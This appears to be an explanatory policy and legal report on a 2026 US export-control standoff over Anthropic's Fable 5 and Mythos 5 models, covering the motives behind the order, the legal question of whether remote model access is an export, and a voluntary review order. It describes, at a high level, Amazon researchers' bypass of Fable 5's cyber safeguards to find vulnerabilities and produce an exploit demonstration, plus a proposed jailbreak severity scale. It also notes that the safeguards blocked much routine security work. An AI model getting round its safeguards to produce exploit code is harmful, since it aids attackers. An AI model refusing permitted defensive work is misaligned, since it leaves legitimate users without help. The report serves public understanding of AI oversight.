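Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. In the first concession, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, after his department had assessed "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption let more than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies use the model (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed off the market.

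On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working out with the government how to extend access to them.

### Why officials acted

In public, the administration mostly blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, wrote on X that officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the bypass, and that Amodei said it posed no serious risk and refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest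 AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and several sources said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI.

Anthropic and a source close to it dispute nearly all of this. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5, and the source says the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat. The source says there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

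Politico's report, reposted as *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), helps reconcile the two accounts. According to the report, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the models, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials who had set a 90-minute deadline could easily take that for a refusal, even if Amodei, who thought the finding was minor, believed his request was reasonable.

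Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, described the decision differently in July testimony to a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision, because an is-informed letter does not require their review.

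A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The agency had only about a day to do this, but the government had been familiar with Mythos Preview since April, so its experts already had some background.

The NSA had its own reasons to worry about Mythos. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark spread online as false news of a breach. A U.S. official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA's own testers had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes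 limits* (2026). Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* quotes Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist who had repeated the remark, as saying that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

Even a much weaker result would help explain the alarm. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

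Anthropic and the administration also disagreed over foreign access. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them overseas. The company later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Press accounts named it as SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the June letter. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked, without any such threat.

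Albergotti reported a more serious suspicion, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His only source was one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the export controls. The evidence for the claim is therefore weak.

Still, worry about foreign access would explain the withdrawal of Mythos 5, which the Amazon finding does not. Mythos 5 already had its cyber safeguards lifted and was available only to vetted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them, though doubts about the partners would have been. When Lutnick relented, he began with Mythos 5 and a list of American organisations, which fits a concern about foreign access. But officials may have named both products simply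 because they share one underlying model.

Most of these explanations are compatible. The NSA's tests and the quarrel over foreign partners had probably made officials nervous before the launch. Amazon's finding then gave them a reason to act, and Friday's calls convinced them that Anthropic would not act first.

### How much the bypass exposed

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials said the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. But Anthropic said the findings it had seen were either harmless or minor and gave no "Mythos-specific uplift", meaning no help that only a Mythos-class model could provide.

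To support this, Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can use the same models and could have disproved it.

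Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, reached the same conclusion after Anthropic showed her the Amazon paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon paper. The vulnerabilities were either publicly known or planted by the researchers, so the test showed little about whether Fable 5 can find new flaws in well-checked software. Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed anything. She argues that they asked for the ordinary help defenders need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and that no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose her to read the paper, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

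Security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other models could do what Amazon had reported. They also found it odd that the government had not restricted OpenAI's comparable product, Daybreak. Fable 5 seemed to them a strange target because its safeguards blocked so much routine work that security staff had joked about it on launch day.

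Moussouris signed too, but she wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper, so the letter adds little to her own account of the paper. The letter also goes too far in describing Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in CAISI's exploit-writing tests, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. The experts' view of Fable 5 as customers received it was better supported.

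### Two theories of control

The open letter and Anthropic's comparison are both based on the assumption that a government should consider what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls this the incremental-risk approach and contrasts it with a capability-based approach, under which a government restricts any model that has a dangerous ability.

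Suppose a new model can write an exploit for a certain browser flaw, and so can three models already on sale. Under the incremental-risk approach, the government leaves the new model alone because an attacker who cannot get it will use one of the others. Under the capability-based approach, the government restricts the new model and, to be consistent, should restrict the other three as well.

The best argument for the incremental-risk approach is that a restriction always does some harm but protects nobody if attackers can use a substitute. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models, which export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Cutting off foreign defenders can also hurt Americans. Swire points out that banks depend on one another across borders, so an attacker who breaks into a poorly protected European bank may find a way into an American one.

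A broad rule can also restrict work it was not meant to cover. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to their control list. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the text, says the wording accidentally covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. An incremental-risk rule is less likely to do this, because the government has to name something the model can do that other models cannot.

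The best argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new, that proof may come from an attack. The approach is also easier to apply, because judging what a model adds requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do, including models released last week. Hoefer doubts that agencies have that expertise.

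Comparing each model only with its rivals could also lead a government to approve a series of releases that are each slightly better than the last but together add up to a large increase in capability. That matters when the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every few months, as AISI estimated in the spring.

The administration's position combined the two. An official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar Mythos had set and so were not a national security threat. That is close to an incremental-risk argument, but it concerns the underlying model, whereas Anthropic's comparison covered only what the Amazon researchers had got out of Fable 5. Officials saw the Amazon finding as a sign that the safeguards could fail.

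Anthropic had given them some grounds for this by saying, on the day of the shutdown, that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If the model behind the safeguards is also the best in the world at exploiting software, the safeguards only delay its misuse. Anthropic answers that the delay is long enough for it to detect attackers and shut them out. Testers, including some from the U.S. government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

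The Amazon finding alone was therefore a weak reason to withdraw Fable 5. A better argument would have been that Anthropic could not detect a serious bypass quickly enough, but officials did not make it publicly.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported, and says it stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris seems to have been wrong when she wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, but right that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders.

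CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If that is a fair summary, it is awkward for the administration, because Kessler had named CAISI as the place where the department assesses models, and its researchers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed officials.

By Anthropic's own comparison, the new classifier does little for security, because any of the weaker models will perform the task it blocks. The classifier makes more sense as one of the concessions needed to get Fable 5 back on the market.

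Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give chosen agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and its staff will help with the testing. It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research. It will work with other developers towards a voluntary industry standard for security and testing.

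Much of this extends Anthropic's existing work with the government, which had included pre-release testing for nearly two years. The commitments would not necessarily have prevented the June crisis, because the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and such testing can't determine what should happen when someone finds a weakness later.

Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The 30 June version has four criteria.

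| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | Even experts can work significantly faster |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or attack techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and online |

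The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. The Amazon finding would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison is right. That criterion follows the incremental-risk approach, so a government that prefers the capability-based approach might reject the score. The same jailbreak would also score lower a year later, once weaker models had caught up, even if it helped attackers just as much.

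A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. But the proposal covers what developers should do, not the score at which a government may order a withdrawal. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the countermeasures would begin after the damage had started.

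In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know that if they do not follow the voluntary path in the executive order, his bureau has tools to limit the spread of models.

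### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic's critics in the administration had other reasons to dislike the company. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American company. The designation barred military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon.

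The digital-rights group EFF calls the designation unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's refusal, and suspects that the export controls may have been another attempt to punish the company. Several Democrats in Congress had similar doubts. Senator Angus King, an independent who caucuses with them, said he was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's known antipathy to the company, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the administration was right to treat these abilities as a security issue but warned against harming American companies and defenders. Sacks and a White House official denied that the export controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute.

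Courts have split over the designation. A federal judge temporarily blocked it in March (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth's Designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

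These rulings concern the designations, so they can't settle why officials acted in June. The August ruling makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, because a court found that the same administration had retaliated against the same company. The September ruling gives the government only limited support, because the judges accepted a concern about Anthropic's control over its models, whereas officials in June were worried about what other people might do with them.

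Meanwhile, government agencies kept using Anthropic's models. The NSA had Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs complained to ClearanceJobs of "three contradictory positions on the same technology": the Pentagon had blacklisted the supplier, the NSA relied on its model, and the Commerce Department restricted the consumer version. The NSA's use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic is an unsafe supplier, but it makes the June fears more believable because the agency had seen for itself what the model could do.

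The June order also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions, Defense One reported. An official said the agency's testers had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing. Officials who had planned the order carefully would presumably have protected that access first, so the order looks more like a hasty decision than a planned campaign against Anthropic.

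Other evidence counts against retaliation as the main motive. Relations had improved since April, the government had approved a long list of Mythos users, and the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. The controls ended within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued.

But dislike of Anthropic probably made officials less patient. Some complained to Axios about the company's tone and about its enlisting a security expert whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, an "attitude fix" might do. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

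OpenAI soon came under pressure too. On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

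## Is using a model from abroad an export?

Under the rules as the Commerce Department had explained them before June 2026, using a model from abroad was probably not an export. In his letter to Anthropic of 12 June, Lutnick nonetheless required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even though people can use a model over the internet while its weights stay in place. No court has ruled on whether he had the power to require one.

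If only sending a model's weights abroad counts as an export, the government can use export law to stop a company from shipping a closed model overseas, but not to stop foreigners from using it remotely, as nearly all of them do. If remote access counts too, officials can cut off any American AI service's foreign users by writing to its provider.

### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of dual-use products, civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Drawings for a machine tool are technology, so emailing them to a factory in Brazil is an export, just as shipping the machine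 would be.

A product can fall under the regulations without needing a licence. BIS lists controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number, and exporters check the list for what they are selling. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted product because of who might receive it or what they might do with it.

An is-informed letter, such as the one Lutnick sent, is private and takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). At a House hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private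 letters rather than rules that apply to everyone. Kessler, who runs BIS, told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

Exports can also happen inside the United States. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled drawings to a Chinese engineer in Ohio can therefore count as an export to China. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but someone on a temporary work visa is.

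Before June, nothing on the list restricted access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The closest attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It put the weights of advanced closed models under export control and limited sales of AI chips by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Reddie describes the list entry for weights as still there but unenforced. Reviving the entry would not settle whether using Fable 5 from abroad is an export, because the entry covered weights and not access to a running model.

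### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick based the June requirement on two provisions, one in the Act and one in the regulations. The provision in the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The provision's purpose fits this case reasonably well, because models that can find and exploit unknown flaws are new, and the National Security Agency's tests had given officials reason to think that they mattered to national security.

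It is less clear that an AI model is a "technology" in the legal sense. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of "technology" includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters are very unlikely to have had anything like Fable 5 in mind.

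Commerce may also have skipped a required procedure. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence supported the decision and whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the Act requires before officials name an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler answered in July that is-informed letters need no review by other departments, but that doesn't settle whether Commerce can use one to avoid the process for emerging technologies. The government could reply that an interim power would be of little use if officials had to finish a long consultation before using it.

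The provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for an item, even one not on the control list, when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve their purposes. Lutnick named this risk in his letter but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis.

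The main difficulty with this ground is the order's worldwide scope. Lutnick's letter, as quoted by News Times, required a licence for access "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That covers people who are not spying for China, such as a lawyer's software developer in Canada and Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying a provision about particular countries to the whole world.

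The government would probably cite diversion, in which a product reaches a forbidden user through a permitted one. Machines are usually diverted through resale, but with an online model, a customer in a friendly country could share an account or pass on the answers, or a Chinese agency could pose as such a customer. The danger is real, but it would also justify restricting Americans, who can share accounts just as easily, and Lutnick did not require licences for them.

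Both provisions apply only if something is exported, re-exported or transferred. Neither one makes access to a model an export.

### One prompt from Toronto

Suppose an American company that makes legal software employs a Canadian developer who works from Toronto. She gives Fable 5 a piece of the company's code that keeps crashing and asks the model to fix it. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends her a corrected version a few seconds later.

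Her prompt travels from Canada to a server in the United States, which runs the model on it. An export in the ordinary sense means sending or taking an item out of the United States. Neither step does that, because the prompt is coming in and the weights stay on the server. A re-export would mean sending the model from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer would mean passing it to someone else within a foreign country. Both would require a copy of the model abroad, and there is none.

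The company might still have released the model's technology to her if using the model revealed it. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either. The developer has not seen the item even briefly, because she sees only the model's answer to her question and cannot read its weights, architecture or source code.

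The answer does cross the border, but it is a few dozen lines of corrected legal software, which nobody has suggested controlling. If she had asked for an exploit against a power company's control system and received one, the answer might be controlled technology. Whether it required a licence would then depend on what the exploit does, just as it would if an American security expert had emailed her the same code.

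The table compares her case with others. The second column follows the traditional understanding of the rules, and the third follows the wording of the 12 June letter, before Commerce granted any exemptions.

| Case | Has the model been exported or released? | Licence under the June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Canada | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights in California | Probably, as a deemed export | Yes |
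| The Canadian developer uses the model from Toronto | No | Yes |
| She uses it while visiting the New York office | No | Yes |
| An American colleague uses it while visiting Toronto | No | Apparently |
| The American colleague uses it in New York | No | No |

Anthropic described the order as one about foreign nationals, but Lutnick's wording also covered exports to any destination. If using the model from Toronto is an export to Canada, the order would apply even to an American visiting the city.

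Export law fits the first two cases best. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who has worked on national security at the Justice Department, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the weights fit the government's powers most cleanly because they are the actual technology. But controlling only the weights would have left the developer in Toronto free to use Fable 5, and would have locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic whom the company might have needed to fix the safeguards.

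### What Commerce had told companies before

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, long before Fable 5, BIS took the view that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions when they built services for foreign customers, and the opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. BIS can change how it interprets its rules, but a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to inform the industry of a change.

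The treatment of finished programs also supports the critics. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code. A company can give a foreign employee in New York a finished program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct some of the source code from it. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet gets much less than that employee, because the program stays on the server. This comparison helps the developer in Toronto less, because the exclusion applies to releases inside the United States, not to software sent abroad.

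Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have used the exception for published software. The regulations don't cover software that its maker has widely disseminated, and Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public. This argument is weak on the ordinary view, because Anthropic offered access to a service and kept the model to itself. But it is stronger if the government is right that giving access to a model releases it, because Anthropic would then have released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived. The government would have to explain why giving access exports the model without also publishing it. Mythos 5 would not qualify for the exception on either view, because only vetted partners could use it.

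The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have this power. It is only a modest sign, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Even if the bill became law, officials would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

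The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over "transactions" and not just exports. That makes the act a more natural basis than export controls for cutting off a service. But the act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review therefore considers this route even shakier than the one Lutnick chose.

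### How the government could defend its reading

Export law has never been limited to physical goods. For this reason, the export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners access to dangerous abilities, the conservative course is to stop access first and debate the technical facts later. This reasonably describes how officials may have seen their duty, but it assumes that access is a deemed export.

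Distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, offers a way to fill that gap. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way. If a rival can rebuild an ability from enough answers, then giving that rival access transfers some of the technology a little at a time, just as sending the drawings for a machine abroad one line at a time would still be an export.

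Distillation is a better reason for stopping customers who send millions of suspicious queries than for requiring a licence for everyone abroad. BIS does not count potential access as a release, and it left object code out of the deemed-export rule despite the risk of reverse engineering. A single request to fix a legal program also reveals almost nothing about the model.

Rozenshtein proposes looking at the model's answers instead of its weights. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. If BIS controls a certain kind of software for cyberattacks, an answer that tells someone how to build it could itself be controlled technology. This approach would avoid the dispute over whether a user had seen the weights, because the user plainly receives the answer.

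This is the most promising of the government's arguments, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. The regulations use the word "required" rather than "necessary", so the government would have to show that a particular answer was required for a particular controlled item. Lutnick identified no such items in his letter, which applied to the models as a whole, even though most requests to Fable 5 have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

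To justify banning all foreign use because of dangerous answers, the government would have to argue that Anthropic could not reliably block them. Rozenshtein recognises that the legal case then depends on how well the safeguards work, which Anthropic and officials disagreed about in June. On this theory, the government had a better case against Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had lifted, than against Fable 5. Yet officials let Mythos 5 return first, only to organisations they had approved.

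Officials could also argue that waiting is risky, since nobody can "un-export" a capability, as Hoefer puts it. This is clearly true of published weights and less so of a closed model, which Anthropic could switch off within hours. But an exploit the model has already written stays with whoever received it, as do the answers a rival has collected for distillation. This risk is a good reason to act quickly against suspicious users, but it is not evidence that Congress gave BIS power over every foreign user.

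### Two earlier disputes over code

In the 1990s the U.S. government restricted exports of strong encryption software, which keeps messages private. Developers challenged the controls in court, partly on free-speech grounds. Hoefer concludes from that period that the government can control code even if it has no physical form. That supports Commerce against the argument that export law covers only physical goods, but it helps little with Fable 5, because people who obtained encryption software had the program itself and could run it on their own computers rather than using it remotely.

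The dispute also illustrates how controls can backfire. William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls as an under secretary at Commerce, discusses this problem in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS. He writes that strict American rules on technologies including encryption, night-vision equipment and communications satellites encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. Reinsch does not oppose controls in principle. He thinks that those who want to export freely ignore how much technology will leak to China and Russia, and he doubts that a technical fix will ever be foolproof.

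The dispute over the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 rule on "intrusion software" is closer to the June case because it concerned hacking tools. Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors protested between 2015 and 2017 because the wording hindered routine work such as international bug bounties. The United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and Wassenaar's members narrowed it to allow harmless security work, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026).

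Critics could improve the Wassenaar rule because they saw the text before it took effect in the United States, whereas Anthropic's customers learned about the June requirement only when their access stopped. The later changes to the Wassenaar rule also matter for Rozenshtein's theory about outputs, because a control on AI answers that ignored those changes could again restrict vulnerability reports. A report that proves a flaw to the software's maker may contain the same code as an attack.

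### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds tools for lawyers and is a customer of Anthropic, asked a court to decide the question. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and named Lutnick among the defendants. Like the company in the Toronto example, it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had been integrating Fable 5 into a product that drafts and manages legal cases. It called the harm from losing the model "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a small company could not catch up after falling behind its competitors.

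Legion argued that the order went beyond the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency law, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's point that no export classification covers access to AI models in the cloud. That is true of the control list, but the government could answer that the military-intelligence provision also covers items that are not on the list. Legion also argued that the models are protected informational materials, but that exemption belongs to the emergency law, which Lutnick had not relied on. Its stronger argument was that access to a model is not an export at all,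 because then neither of Lutnick's grounds would apply.

Legion also had to address the fact that Anthropic, not the government, had switched off the models, including for Americans. It argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only complied under threat of penalties. Anthropic, which was still negotiating with officials, responded to the suit by saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

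The court never decided whether the order was lawful, because Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed the dismissal in a 31 July note, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). With its access restored, Legion had little reason to keep paying lawyers to settle the question for the rest of the industry.

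Commerce has not abandoned its reading of the law. In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, including deemed exports, which implies that it had needed one before. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he also reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

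Mayer Brown warns that BIS could use the same reasoning against any company whose AI products foreigners use over the internet, especially tools that find vulnerabilities. It also says BIS may have been concerned only with what these particular models could do for attackers. A company that receives the next letter will not know which reading applies. It will have to comply, or risk criminal and civil penalties while it challenges the letter in court.

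## Is the voluntary review of new models a licence in practice?

Ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order that lets developers volunteer their strongest models for government review before release. In the order, he disclaimed any licensing requirement. But for the few American companies with the most capable closed models, the review works much like a licence, because a company that declines it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The review lacks much of what makes a licence tolerable to a business, though, such as published rules and some assurance that an approved product can stay on sale.

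### What Trump ordered

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA director consults other officials and decides which models pass the threshold for "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

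Earlier rules and bills, including California's SB 1047, instead used a computing threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, explains the trade-off in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. A developer knows how much computing it will use before training starts, but more efficient methods or a small amount of further training can make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold. A test of abilities avoids that problem, but a developer cannot easily predict the result, especially if the test is secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, with classified methods of assessment. Hacking ability is harder to express as a number than key length, but officials could at least publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

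The agencies also had to design the voluntary review. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order does not limit how long everyone else may have to wait for the model.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials still keep their powers under other laws. Lutnick relied on export law, so his letter did not break the order's wording, though it fitted its spirit badly. Even if it had broken the wording, Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the order, because it gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

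Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft, which gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30 but was otherwise nearly identical, including the clause against licensing. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to Politico, as cited by Gizmodo, Sacks had told him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Politico was also given a simpler explanation, that the top chief executives could not come to the signing.

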